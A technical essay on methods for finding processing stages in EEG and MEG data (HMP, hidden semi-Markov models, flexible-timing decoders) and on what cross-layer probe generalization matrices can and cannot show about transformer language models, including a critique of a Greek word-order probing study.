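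They tried this on a memory experiment in which 20 people learned 32 pairs of words and later judged whether two words had belonged together. Some words appeared in two pairs, which made the right memory harder to find. People took 1,189 milliseconds on average to recognize these pairs and 994 milliseconds to recognize pairs whose words had appeared only once. The best model of the EEG had five bumps and therefore six stages, because the time before the first bump also counts as a stage. The conditions differed reliably only in the fourth and fifth stages, which correspond to retrieving the memory and deciding on the answer in the group's ACT-R model. Allowing all six durations to vary between conditions gave better predictions for only eight of the 20 people.

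The number of stages was less certain. A sixth bump improved the prediction for 15 of the 20 people, which is statistically significant, but the researchers kept five bumps. One reason was that a simpler five-bump model based on ACT-R predicted the data better overall than the six-bump model. But it did better for only 12 people, which could easily happen by chance, so the number of stages depends partly on which theory one finds convincing.

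Fitting such a model means considering every possible placement of the bumps. With one reading every 10 milliseconds, there are about 31 million ways to place five bumps in a 1.04-second trial. Hidden semi-Markov models can add up the probabilities of all of them without calculating each one separately.

### How the hidden multivariate pattern method works

Weindel, van Maanen and Borst (2024), in *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*, generalized this approach into HMP, a method that locates a series of brief events between a stimulus and the response. Researchers can choose the expected shape of an event and the distribution of the intervals between events, and the fitting procedure can estimate the number of events.

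The first step is template matching. The template H is usually half a sine wave lasting 50 milliseconds. At each time t, HMP compares it with the signal s in each channel c, which can be a sensor or a principal component:

h(t, c) = Σ s(t + l, c) · H(l)

The sum runs over the template's successive readings l. The result is high when the signal rises and falls like the template, and negative when the signal does the opposite.

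Next, HMP combines the channels. Each event i has a weight ω(c, i) for each channel, and the evidence for that event at time t is

m(t, i) = exp( Σ [ h(t, c) · ω(c, i) − ω(c, i)² / 2 ] )

with the sum running over the channels. Suppose there are two channels and an event has weights of 2 and −1. If the template scores at some moment are also 2 and −1, the exponent is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the evidence is about 12. If both scores are zero, the exponent is −2.5, and the evidence is about 0.08. Subtracting half of each squared weight means that an event with large weights needs a correspondingly strong signal.

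Many moments in a noisy trial will resemble an event by chance, so HMP also uses the order of the events and the usual intervals between them. It does this in two passes. The forward pass calculates

α(t, i) = m(t, i) · Σ α(u, i − 1) · p(t − u)

where u runs over all the earlier times at which the previous event could have occurred, and p is the probability of the interval between the two. The backward pass starts at the response and works out how well the rest of the trial would fit if event i had occurred at t. Multiplying the two results, and scaling the products so that they add up to 1 over the whole trial, gives the probability that the event occurred at each moment.

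Weindel and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated trial that has events at 50, 150 and 350 milliseconds. With the template alone, the first and third events matched the signal at the same moments. Adding the order of the events and the intervals between them left evidence for the first event only around 50 milliseconds and for the third only around 350.

The weights and average intervals come from expectation maximization, as in HSMM-MVPA. To find the number of events, HMP starts with one event at the beginning of the trial and adjusts it until the fit stops improving. It then looks for another event after that one, and continues until it reaches the average response time. A model with I events and C channels has

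I × C + I + 1

free parameters: one weight per event and channel, and one parameter for each interval, including the interval between the last event and the response. Three events in ten channels require 30 + 4 = 34 parameters, and four events require 40 + 5 = 45.

In HMP, an operation can continue after the event that marks the start of the next one. For example, someone may still be weighing a decision after starting to move a finger. The method works as long as the peaks of the events come in the same order. The interval between two events therefore measures the time until the next operation starts, which may be shorter than the full duration of the previous one.

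### What happens when the assumptions fail

HMP assumes that events are brief, that they occur in a fixed sequence and that all of them occur on every trial. Weindel and colleagues tested these assumptions on simulated EEG without any noise, so that every error would come from the assumption they had broken. They used 1,000 trials with four events each. When all the assumptions held, HMP found the four events and recovered the average intervals accurately. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

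| Change to the simulation | The changed event | The other events |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth event depends on the stimulus and not on the third event | Missed | Found as accurately as before |
| The third and fourth events occur at the same time on average | Both found, at the wrong times | Found |
| The second event is a continuing 10-hertz oscillation | Missed | Found |
| The third event occurs on 40% of trials | Found, with slightly wrong times | Found |
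| The third event occurs on 20% of trials | Missed | Found, with little change |

The out-of-sequence event disappeared because it could fall before or after its neighbours, so their positions didn't help locate it. The timing of the event that occurred on 40% of trials was less accurate because HMP also assigned it a time on the other 60%.

These failures would be hard to notice in real data, because the remaining events look normal. If HMP finds no event for an operation, the operation may still have taken place out of sequence, as a sustained state, or on a minority of trials. A steadily held goal, like the task rule in the experiment by Hebart and colleagues, might produce a detectable event only when it forms. Researchers who want to apply HMP to a language model need to check whether the model's processing meets the same assumptions.

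Noise makes HMP's estimates less accurate. In simulations with 1,000 trials and an event signal as strong as the noise, HMP recovered the events almost perfectly. When the signal was only a tenth as strong, HMP still detected all three events in one simulation and four out of five in another, but its estimates of their times and scalp patterns were noticeably off. More trials can compensate for a weaker signal. HMP also misses some events if its template is longer than the real events, and it may count one event twice if the template is shorter.

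### An extra event for rare letters

Weindel and colleagues tested HMP on real EEG using a task for which earlier research predicts an extra step. Forty people watched letters and pressed a button to indicate whether each was the target, which appeared rarely. Rare targets produce a positive voltage called the P3, which many researchers associate with decision making. The team fitted separate models to the rare and frequent letters and used HMP to determine the number of events in each.

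HMP found four events for rare letters and three for frequent ones. The extra event came 365 milliseconds after the letter on average, with a standard deviation of 77 milliseconds, and its scalp pattern resembled the P3. It can't be due to more data, because there were fewer trials with rare letters. When the researchers aligned the trials to the time of this event, the P3 was much sharper than in the usual average, which suggests that the P3 looks wide in that average largely because its timing varied between trials.

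HMP estimates one number of events for a whole condition, but people may not perform every trial in the same way. In *Sequence models for by-trial decoding of cognitive strategies from neural data*, Den Otter, Weindel and colleagues (2025) studied people who compared the contrast of two striped patterns, either quickly or accurately. HMP found three events under time pressure and four when accuracy mattered. The researchers then trained a neural network to reproduce HMP's estimates from the EEG. The network also detected the fourth event on some of the hurried trials, and people were more likely to answer correctly on those trials.

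Rerunning HMP on subsets of the data supported this. It found four events in the one-third of hurried trials where the network had given the most evidence for the extra event, but only three in the one-third of accuracy trials where it had given the least. The conditions therefore differed largely in how often people took the extra step.

### Decoders that switch at different times

HSMM-MVPA and HMP do not use labels such as the angle of a stripe or the identity of a sound, so they can find a stage that nobody expected but can't show what information the brain holds during it. Temporal generalization has the opposite strengths, but its usual form assumes that every trial follows the same timing. *Temporally Unconstrained Decoding Reveals Consistent but Time-Varying Stages of Stimulus Processing* (Vidaurre, Myers and colleagues, 2018) combines the two ideas.

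In their method, each hidden state is a decoder. Temporally unconstrained decoding uses only a handful of decoders instead of one for every time point, and each trial can switch from one to the next at its own time. For trial s at time t, the prediction is

Y(s, t) = X(s, t) · Σ γ(s, t, k) · w(k)

where X is the brain activity, w(k) is the set of weights for decoder k, and γ(s, t, k) is the probability that this decoder is active at that moment. The weights are the same for all trials, but the probabilities are not. To obtain the weights, the researchers first train decoders in the standard way and group together those that work at each other's times. They then refine the weights while still assuming a common schedule, and only afterwards let the timing vary between trials.

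Vidaurre and colleagues used a simulation to show how variable timing affects a generalization matrix. They created 200 trials that passed through the same five states in the same order, but the states' durations varied from trial to trial. These differences accumulated, so the trials drifted further apart over time. Standard decoding produced a matrix that was sharp at the start and blurred later, as if the brain had begun to hold information in a more lasting form. Jitter can therefore make a changing code look stable, as Myers and colleagues suggested. It can also make a few stages look like many, since the standard decoders seemed to form many more than five states when the researchers grouped them by similarity.

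The team then reanalysed the MEG recordings from the remembered-angle experiment by Myers and colleagues. Three to six decoders with flexible timing predicted the difference between the angle on the screen and the remembered one better than standard decoding did. However, the method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the correct answer for a test trial to decide when each decoder is active in that trial. The researchers corrected for this by measuring how much accuracy the method gained on data with shuffled labels.

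A link with behaviour provides more independent support, because the model was not given response times. In a typical session, the decoders became active in the same order on fast and slow trials, but about 250 milliseconds earlier on the fast ones. Their timing also predicted people's response times, even after the researchers controlled for how close the two angles were. The researcher sets the number of decoders in advance, however, so the method does not discover the number of stages.

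### When two tasks overlap

The need for a fixed sequence is a serious limitation when people do two things at once. *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* (Den Otter, Dame and colleagues, 2026) analysed EEG from 24 people who identified the colour of a square and then the pitch of a tone. The tone came either 300 or 1,200 milliseconds after the square. With the long gap, people had almost always finished the first task before the second began, but with the short gap, an event from the second task could fall between two events from the first, and its position could differ from trial to trial.

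The researchers therefore fitted HMP only to trials with the long gap, separately for each task. The number of events it found depended on the template length, which they had to choose first. A 20-millisecond template gave six events for each task, while a 60-millisecond template gave three for the first task and two for the second. They chose 50 milliseconds because that length and slightly shorter and longer ones all gave three events per task. They called these events encoding, central and response, following existing theories of multitasking.

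A neural network trained on HMP's results from the long-gap trials was then applied to the overlapping, short-gap trials. It found the three operations of each task in the usual order, but the two tasks combined in six different sequences. In five of these, the second task began before the response operation of the first. Response times on the first task differed between the six sequences, but their average was almost the same with a short gap (567 milliseconds) as with a long one (571 milliseconds), so an analysis of the averages would have missed this variation.

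Den Otter and colleagues conclude that people use the same mental operations whether or not the tasks overlap. Their network's internal representations of each operation were very similar in the two conditions. But the network could only label each moment as one of the operations it had learned or as none of them, so it could not have identified a new operation that people use only when tasks overlap.

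## What changes when milliseconds are replaced by layers?

A researcher can run temporal generalization on a language model by training a probe at each layer and testing it at every other layer. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) adapts King and Dehaene's method in this way, as cross-layer generalization, to study Greek word order. The procedure stays almost the same because a linear classifier works equally well on voltages and hidden-state values. But the same matrix of test scores can mean something different, because a model builds each hidden state by adding to the previous one, and a brain does not.

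### Matching the parts

| Brain recording | Language model | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor (about 300 in MEG) | One number in the hidden state (thousands per layer) | A sensor has a location, but a single number has no fixed meaning |
| Trial | Prompt | Repeating a prompt gives the same hidden states |
| Time | Layer or token position | There are two axes instead of one |
| Measurement noise | Variation in everything else the prompt contains | This variation is not random |
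| Participant | Model | Copies of a model are identical, so a study of one model has one participant |

Elhage and colleagues explain why a single number in the residual stream has no fixed meaning. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically. An ordinary linear probe can work just as well after the rotation, because its weights can rotate too. But a researcher can't learn anything from the positions of the numbers the probe relies on, as one can from the positions of electrodes.

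The difference in noise matters more in practice. Zacharopoulos and colleagues switched off dropout, a source of deliberate randomness in training, so each prompt had only one possible set of hidden states. Neuroscientists often average repeated trials to reduce noise, but repeating a prompt adds no information. Two classes of prompts are hard to separate because the rest of their content varies. If the classes are questions about Texas and California, the prompts will also differ in their cities, wording and length.

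Much of this other content stays in the hidden state from layer to layer, so researchers need held-out prompts for every cell of the matrix, just as they need held-out trials in MEG. With 8,192 numbers per hidden state and only 1,000 training prompts, a linear probe can usually memorize the prompts and separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. More prompts solve that problem, but they don't help when other content always accompanies the label. If every Texas prompt mentions Dallas and every California prompt mentions Oakland, the probe may detect only the city.

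### Why information persists by default

At a given token position, let u(ℓ) be everything that layer ℓ adds to the residual stream, from both attention and the perceptron. The hidden state at a later layer ℓ′ is then

h(ℓ′) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ + 1) + … + u(ℓ′)

A probe trained at layer ℓ has a vector of weights w and a constant b. When a researcher tests it at layer ℓ′, its score for a prompt is

w · h(ℓ′) + b = [w · h(ℓ) + b] + w · u(ℓ + 1) + … + w · u(ℓ′)

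The part in square brackets is the score the same prompt received at layer ℓ, so the new score is the old score plus whatever the later layers added along w. If they added nothing, or the same amount for every prompt, the differences between scores stay the same and so does the AUC. The AUC can change only if the additions differ between prompts.

Layers can also add a great deal without writing along w, the direction a probe uses. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given w by only about 1%, though layers do not write in random directions.

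A brain has no such running sum. Sensor readings at 300 milliseconds are not the readings at 100 milliseconds plus some additions, and neural activity generally dies away unless something sustains it. A square generalization matrix from a brain is therefore some evidence that the brain is keeping a pattern active. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, it may mean only that one layer wrote the information and no later layer interfered with it. If a Texas probe works from layer 20 to layer 60, the information is available throughout, but possibly no layer is maintaining or using it. A failure to generalize to later layers does need an explanation, which must lie in what those layers wrote.

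### A six-layer example

Suppose a six-layer model answers questions about state capitals, half about cities in Texas and half about cities in California. Two directions in its residual stream, A and B, are at right angles.

- Layer 2 adds 0.6 along A if the state is Texas and −0.6 if it is California.
- Layer 5 cancels that addition and instead adds 0.6 or −0.6 along B.
- The other layers write nothing along A or B.

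The rest of the prompts' content varies along each direction with a standard deviation of 1. For one Texas prompt, this other content might contribute 0.3 along A and −0.2 along B. The hidden state would then change as follows:

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Along B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

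From layer 2 on, the two classes differ by 1.2 standard deviations along one of the directions, which gives an AUC of about 0.80, as in the earlier example with three sensors. With enough prompts, the whole matrix is:

| Trained at | Tested at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
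| Layer 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Layer 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Layer 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In this model, only layers 2 and 5 made relevant writes to the state, so the size of a block shows how many layers passed before the next such write, not how long a process lasted. In a brain recording, these two blocks would suggest two sustained stages with a sharp boundary between them.

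The matrix looks different if layer 5 adds the copy along B but leaves the original along A. Probes from layers 2 to 4 then keep their AUC of 0.80 at layers 5 and 6. A new probe trained at layer 5 can combine both directions and reaches 0.88, but it scores only 0.73 at layers 2 to 4, because half of its weight is on B, which carries no information there. This cell passes the conjunction test, since 0.73 is below both 0.80 and 0.88, even though the original code is intact. So a late probe that fails on early layers may only show that the model added something, whereas if an early probe fails on late layers, those layers must have removed the information, reversed it or buried it under other content.

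Real layers are able to erase. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a perceptron layer can remove a stored vector by reading it and writing its negative, and that a parallel layer can store a new value in the same place. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, observed erasure in a trained model with four layers. They followed the output of one attention head, which is one of several units that carry out attention side by side in a layer. To measure how much of the head's output v was left in the hidden state h, they calculated

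(h · v) / (v · v)

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. Across 300 text samples, the typical value was about 1 after the head wrote in the first layer, and it stayed there through the second. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and the value fell to 0.12. When the researchers prevented those heads from reading the first head's output, the value was still 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to what the first head had written. The experiment concerned a single head in one small model.

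Larger models also show signs of erasure. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the direction of each layer's addition with the existing hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B. An addition that points against the existing state suggests erasure, one at right angles suggests new information, and one that points the same way strengthens what is there. After the first few layers, additions in the rest of the first half of the model mostly pointed against the existing state, while those in the second half mostly pointed the same way. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this change in direction to estimate how many of a model's layers do substantial computation.

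If the pattern also applies to the information that a probe targets, early probes should generalize less widely than late ones on any task. However, Csordás and colleagues averaged over whole hidden states from only ten mathematics problems. They also note that their measure does not reveal new information in a layer that erases and writes at the same time, as layer 5 does in the example.

### A network between brain and transformer

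In *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* (2021), Rogers, Cox and colleagues ran temporal generalization on an artificial network that works more like a brain. The network simulates how people connect an object's appearance with its name and other properties. Hidden layers link its visual and verbal units to 25 hub units, with signals traveling in both directions. The researchers trained it on 90 simulated items of three kinds, such as animals, objects and plants. They then gave it an item's appearance and recorded the hub over 32 updates as the network settled into a stable state. To imitate a recording from a few electrodes, they used only three hub units at a time and added a little noise.

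Classifiers could tell two kinds of item apart as soon as the input reached the hub. Those trained on early states worked for only a few updates, while those trained on late states worked for more updates but failed on early states. This happened because the hub's activity followed a curved path, so the direction that separated the two kinds kept rotating. In simulations where activity moved in a straight line, the early classifiers kept working. Rogers and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight patients who named pictures while electrodes recorded from the surface of the brain. The range of times over which each classifier worked kept widening until about 470 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

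Like a brain, this network uses the same connections at every step, and activity in its hub fades unless other units renew it. A stable code late in processing therefore means that the units are keeping one another active. In a transformer, the hidden state can also follow a curved path, but an early probe fails only if a later layer changes the hidden state along the direction that the probe reads.

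The network settles gradually and has no built-in stages. Yet when Rogers and colleagues sorted its classifiers into ten groups by when they worked, the groups followed one another in "overlapping waves". The researchers had chosen the number ten, and other numbers gave similar results. Similarly, finding distinct groups of probes in a cross-layer matrix would not show that a language model has distinct stages.

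### Depth, weights and vector length

A standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question, so a single forward pass has no counterpart to human response time. Researchers therefore can't sort prompts into fast and slow ones, as Vidaurre and colleagues did with trials, though the layer at which Texas appears may still differ between prompts. To get more steps, the model has to generate more tokens, unless it is one of the less common depth-recurrent models, which run some of their layers repeatedly.

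Each layer of a standard transformer also has its own weights, so if layer 20 can look up a state's capital, layer 40 can do so only if it has separately learned to. If a representation of Texas appears after the last layer that can use it, the model can't return to that layer within the same forward pass. Separate weights also limit reactivation. A brain area can become active twice, but a pattern that disappears from a transformer's residual stream can return only if a second layer has also learned to write it.

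Hidden states also tend to get longer as layers add to them. Ferrando and colleagues report that their length grows exponentially with depth in several models. This growth can weaken a probe even if no layer erases anything. Suppose layers 3 and 4 in the six-layer example wrote enough unrelated content to double the standard deviation along A from 1 to 2. The difference between Texas and California would still be 1.2, but the AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.66.

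Before a layer uses the hidden state, it rescales the vector to a standard size. Information that layer 2 writes and no later layer reinforces therefore makes up a shrinking share of what later layers receive. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) shows that this rescaling makes otherwise independent parts of the hidden state interfere with one another. A large addition in one direction reduces what the next layer reads in all the others.

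Researchers have to decide whether to probe the original vectors or the rescaled ones, and the persistence equation holds exactly only for the original ones. Rescaling divides each prompt's vector by a different number, so it can change which prompt scores higher. If two prompts have scores of 2 and 3 and their vectors have lengths of 10 and 20, the rescaled scores are 0.20 and 0.15.

Some new architectures replace the running sum. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Depth Memory* (2026) describe models in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. Layer 3 could give almost no weight to something that layer 2 wrote, while layer 6 gives it a high weight. The information would then disappear and return without any layer erasing or rewriting it. In such models, information no longer persists by default, and a reactivation pattern would be easy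 to produce. *Depth Memory* also describes a less resource-intensive version that adds up the outputs within each block of layers, so the equation still partly applies inside a block.

### Layers, tokens or both?

The hidden states for a prompt form a grid, with layers on one axis and token positions on the other. A researcher can build a generalization matrix along either axis or across the whole grid:

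| Matrix | Example | Plan it could reveal | Plan it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer at one position | All layers at the last word of the Dallas question | Steps within one forward pass, such as Texas and then Austin | A goal at another position, or a plan that lasts several words |
| Token by token at one layer | The newline after "fright" and each word of the next line | A rhyme target that later positions hold in the same form | A target that stays at the newline until the model needs it, or a step at another layer |
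| Both axes | Every layer and position in the couplet | A goal that moves between positions and layers | A goal that changes form as it moves |

A matrix for one position may not show whether the model computed information there or moved it from another position. If Texas becomes decodable at the last word of the question, the model may have worked out the state in that layer, or it may have done so earlier, at the word "Dallas", and then moved the result to the end through attention. If attention moved only the final answer, a probe at the last word would not find Texas in any layer, even though the model had used it.

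Information does not persist by default along the token axis, because each position begins with the vector for its own token rather than the hidden state from the previous position. A square matrix therefore does need an explanation here, as it does in a brain. The model may pass the rhyme target from word to word, or it may retrieve the target separately at each word, from the newline or from "fright".

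But a plan does not have to produce such a square, because earlier hidden states remain available. The target can stay at the newline until the last position retrieves it, and the matrix would then show a gap that looks like forgetting. Recurrent networks, by contrast, have to carry any information used later from one word to the next. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an early study in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes across the time steps of such a network.

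The token axis adds two difficulties. Second lines differ in length, so a researcher has to align them by either the newline or the rhyme word. The rhyme word also becomes easier to predict from the text as the line goes on. After "and hoped that dawn would end the", a probe may predict "night" from the words already written, whether or not the model chose the word in advance.

A matrix that covers both layers and token positions can follow information from one position to another, but it requires many probes and scores. For a model with 80 layers and a text of 20 tokens, training one probe at each layer and position takes 1,600 probes, and testing each probe at every layer and position produces 2.56 million scores. Moving information also tends to change its form. Elhage and colleagues show that an attention head multiplies what it reads by two weight matrices before it writes the result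 at the new position. A probe trained at the old position may therefore fail at the new one even if the head has copied the information in full.

The grid also changes what it means for one step to come before another. Brain activity at 100 milliseconds can in principle influence anything that happens later, but a transformer's hidden state can directly influence only higher layers, at its own position or later ones. If a rhyme target first appears at layer 60 of the newline, it can't influence the first 60 layers at the next word, except through the token the model writes. A goal can therefore guide a computation inside the model only if it is at a lower layer and at the same or an earlier position.

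Plans for later words may have to form in even lower layers than this rule requires. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers at the earlier positions of a text and found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model had hardly any effect on later positions, apart from a few layers near the top. If this is also true of verse, a rhyme target that appears only in the second half of the layers at the newline will probably have little influence on the next line.

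Patching across the grid of layers and positions can directly test where information moves. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about family relations and asked how two of the people were related. They changed one relation in a story, then restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position. If restoring it at the changed word brings back the original answer, the decisive information has not yet moved to later positions. If restoring it at the last position brings back the answer, the information has already arrived there.

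### Does the order of layers match the timing of the brain?

Using layers in place of time would be easier to justify if the order of the layers matched the order of processing in the brain. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*. Nine epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded from the surface of their brains, and the researchers gave the podcast's transcript to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For each layer, they fitted linear models that used the hidden states to predict brain activity at different times, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, and noted when the prediction was best.

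Deeper layers best matched later brain activity. For words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the correlation between a layer's number and the delay at which it best matched brain activity was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region important for language. It was above 0.9 in two other language areas, but an area close to the early auditory cortex showed no clear relationship. The real layers also matched the order in the brain significantly better than artificial layers made by blending the first and last ones. The researchers made this comparison to test whether early layers might simply represent the previous word, late layers the current word, and the layers between a blend of the two.

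Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, found the same order in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They compared nine layers from each of nine models and found an average correlation of 0.99. The order also appeared in recurrent models, so it does not depend on the transformer design, but it was absent in untrained models. Within one family of models, the correlation rose with size, from 0.44 (not significant) in the smallest to 0.96 in the largest. In another model, it rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context.

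These results support treating layers as an ordered sequence, but they don't give a way to convert layers into milliseconds. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the layer that best predicts brain activity comes relatively earlier in larger models. The results also don't show that a cross-layer matrix can be read the same way as a temporal one. Both teams fitted a new linear model for each comparison, so a layer can match brain activity at 300 milliseconds whether or not the information has the same form as in the previous layer. Since participants only listened, neither study shows that a model and a brain pass through the same intermediate goals.

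The match in timing does not imply that layers correspond to successive brain areas either. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used fMRI recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. The brain areas that the models predicted best stayed much the same from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may predict brain activity largely because of information that all their layers preserve, as one would expect from a residual stream. Their study does not contradict the findings on timing, because fMRI is too slow to show the order of events within a word. They also relied mainly on models that read text in both directions, for which Raugel and colleagues found a much weaker match in timing.

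Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a brain area may work more like a recurrent network, which goes through its steps over time instead of over layers. A listener's brain also begins to process the next word before it finishes the previous one. When a language model writes, it takes one token through all its layers before it starts the next. A second of brain activity therefore corresponds to several overlapping columns of the model's grid, rather than to a single row or column.

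## What have cross-layer matrices shown in language models, and how can they mislead?

Zacharopoulos and colleagues used cross-layer generalization to study what happens to grammatical information in a language model's late layers. Probes usually read this information best in the middle layers and less well near the output, but the drop could mean either that the information fades or that it changes form. The researchers concluded that it changes form, and that late layers encode word order in the opposite way from early ones. Their evidence supports only part of this conclusion, and other cross-layer matrices can have the same weaknesses.

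### Word order in Greek sentences

The study used Greek versions of sentences such as "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". In Greek, the clause can put the subject first ("that the student likes"), which the researchers call canonical, or the verb first ("that likes the student"), which they call non-canonical. The meaning is the same in both orders because the form of the article shows that the student does the liking. The researchers generated 128 sentences from a fixed list of nouns and verbs, in pairs that differed only in this order. They ran the sentences through Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek-English model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

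At each layer, they took the hidden states of all tokens after "that" and reduced them to four numbers: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). Each probe therefore had only four weights and a constant. The two sentences in a pair contain the same words, so these statistics are the same before the first layer. Any later difference must come from how the model processes word order.

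Probes could tell the two orders apart starting in the early layers. Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. In the matrix, probes trained on a single layer between roughly 5 and 19 also worked on most other layers in that range, while probes trained on later layers transferred less well.

The researchers then trained a single probe on the combined data from layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each earlier layer. Its AUC was significantly below 0.5 across several consecutive early layers. In those layers, it labelled 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences and 98.0% of the canonical ones as canonical. The weights of the single-layer probes also changed sign around layer 22. A larger set of 1,024 sentences and two related models gave the same overall pattern.

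### Does the code reverse?

The two percentages mainly show that the probe's threshold no longer fits, and they are weak evidence of a reversal. The probe called nearly every sentence canonical, whatever its order, so its accuracy was 49.3%. This would also happen if the probe still ranked the sentences well but all the scores had moved up by the same amount. The percentages are compatible with almost any AUC, because they don't show how the probe ranked the sentences it labelled canonical. The AUC would be 0.98 if the canonical sentences in that group all scored higher than the non-canonical ones, and about 0.01 if they all scored lower.

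Such a shift can easily arise because hidden states tend to grow in norm with depth, which also increases their variance. Zacharopoulos and colleagues rescaled each feature by its median and spread, but do not specify which layers they calculated these from. If they used the late layers, nearly every sentence would have unusually low variance in the early layers, and the probe could easily put them all in the same class.

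The claim of a reversal therefore rests on the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, and on the change in the weights. Weights are harder to interpret than they seem because a classifier also uses them to suppress noise, as Carlson, Grootswagers and Robinson (2019) explain in *An introduction to time-resolved decoding analysis for M/EEG*, citing Haufe and colleagues. If one sensor picks up a signal plus background noise and another picks up only the noise, the classifier can subtract the second from the first. The second sensor then gets a large negative weight although it carries no signal.

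The same effect can reverse a weight from one layer to the next. Suppose a probe uses two features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The classes differ by the same amounts at both layers, but at layer Y the features have become correlated:

| | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Class difference in feature 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Class difference in feature 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between the features | 0 | 0.8 |
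| Best weights | 1.2 and 0.6 | 2.0 and −1.0 |
| AUC of the layer's own probe | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUC of the other layer's probe | 0.72 | 0.77 |

At layer Y, feature 2 helps more by cancelling the noise in feature 1 than through its own signal, so its weight becomes negative. Both transfer scores are also lower than both layers' own scores. The matrix would therefore pass the conjunction test for a changed code, although the difference between the classes is the same at both layers.

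Correlations do seem to matter in real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) trained a separate linear translator for each layer of a Pythia model to turn that layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Applying one layer's translator at another layer made the predictions worse, and the drop was larger when the two layers' covariances were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). Covariances describe how much the numbers in the hidden state vary and how they vary together.

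A researcher can check whether a sign change is real by computing the difference between the class averages for each feature. For a standard linear classifier, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives the same information. At layer Y, this multiplication turns the weights of 2.0 and −1.0 back into differences of 1.2 and 0.6.

Correlations are a less likely explanation for the Greek result, because Zacharopoulos and colleagues report that the weights on all four features changed sign together. If canonical sentences had higher values on every feature at every layer, no pattern of correlations could make all four weights negative. Correlations could do so if canonical sentences had higher values on some features and lower values on others. The late probes are also the least reliable, since they perform close to chance. The class differences for the four features at each layer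 would largely show whether correlations explain the result, but the paper does not include them.

A probe's AUC can fall below chance at another layer even if no feature's signal reverses. At a layer where the class differences were 0.2 and 1.2 and the features were uncorrelated, the layer Y probe would have an AUC of 0.40. Both differences are still positive, but the probe subtracts the second feature, which now carries most of the signal.

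Zacharopoulos and colleagues discuss three other explanations. They argue that if the late layers had lost the information, transfer would be near chance in both directions, without a 99.3% bias towards one class. If the late probe were a poor match for the early layers, they argue, its errors would vary instead of nearly all going the same way. Both arguments depend on the one-sided labels, which a shifted threshold alone could produce. Their argument against the third explanation, that later layers compress the features, is stronger because compression could bias the labels but would be less likely to reverse all four weights at about the same layer. The researchers acknowledge that only an intervention, such as removing the late-layer representations, could establish their account conclusively.

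A reversal around layer 22 is plausible. The title's further claim, that late layers recode syntax "canonically", has much less support. A below-chance AUC is symmetrical, so the late probe tends to rank canonical sentences as non-canonical just as much as the reverse. Only the one-sided labels favour the canonical order. The researchers also point out that the canonical order is always subject-first in their sentences, and that the model may be moving towards the most frequent form.

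The choice of features limits what the result implies about the residual stream. Variance, skewness and kurtosis are not weighted sums of the hidden state, so the persistence equation does not apply to them. Unrelated additions to the stream can change all three even if the information about word order stays where it was. Word order is also a property of the input, so the study does not test whether a model forms an intermediate goal.

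### Matrices for numbers and preferences

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports a full matrix for a simpler kind of information, the value of a number in the text, from 0 to 999. The researchers trained a probe to read this value from the hidden states at each layer of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, then tested each probe on all the other layers. Apart from the first and last layers, the probes transferred very well, even between distant layers. The researchers attribute this mainly to the residual stream. The matrix is a filled square, as one would expect if the model read a number and then left the information in place.

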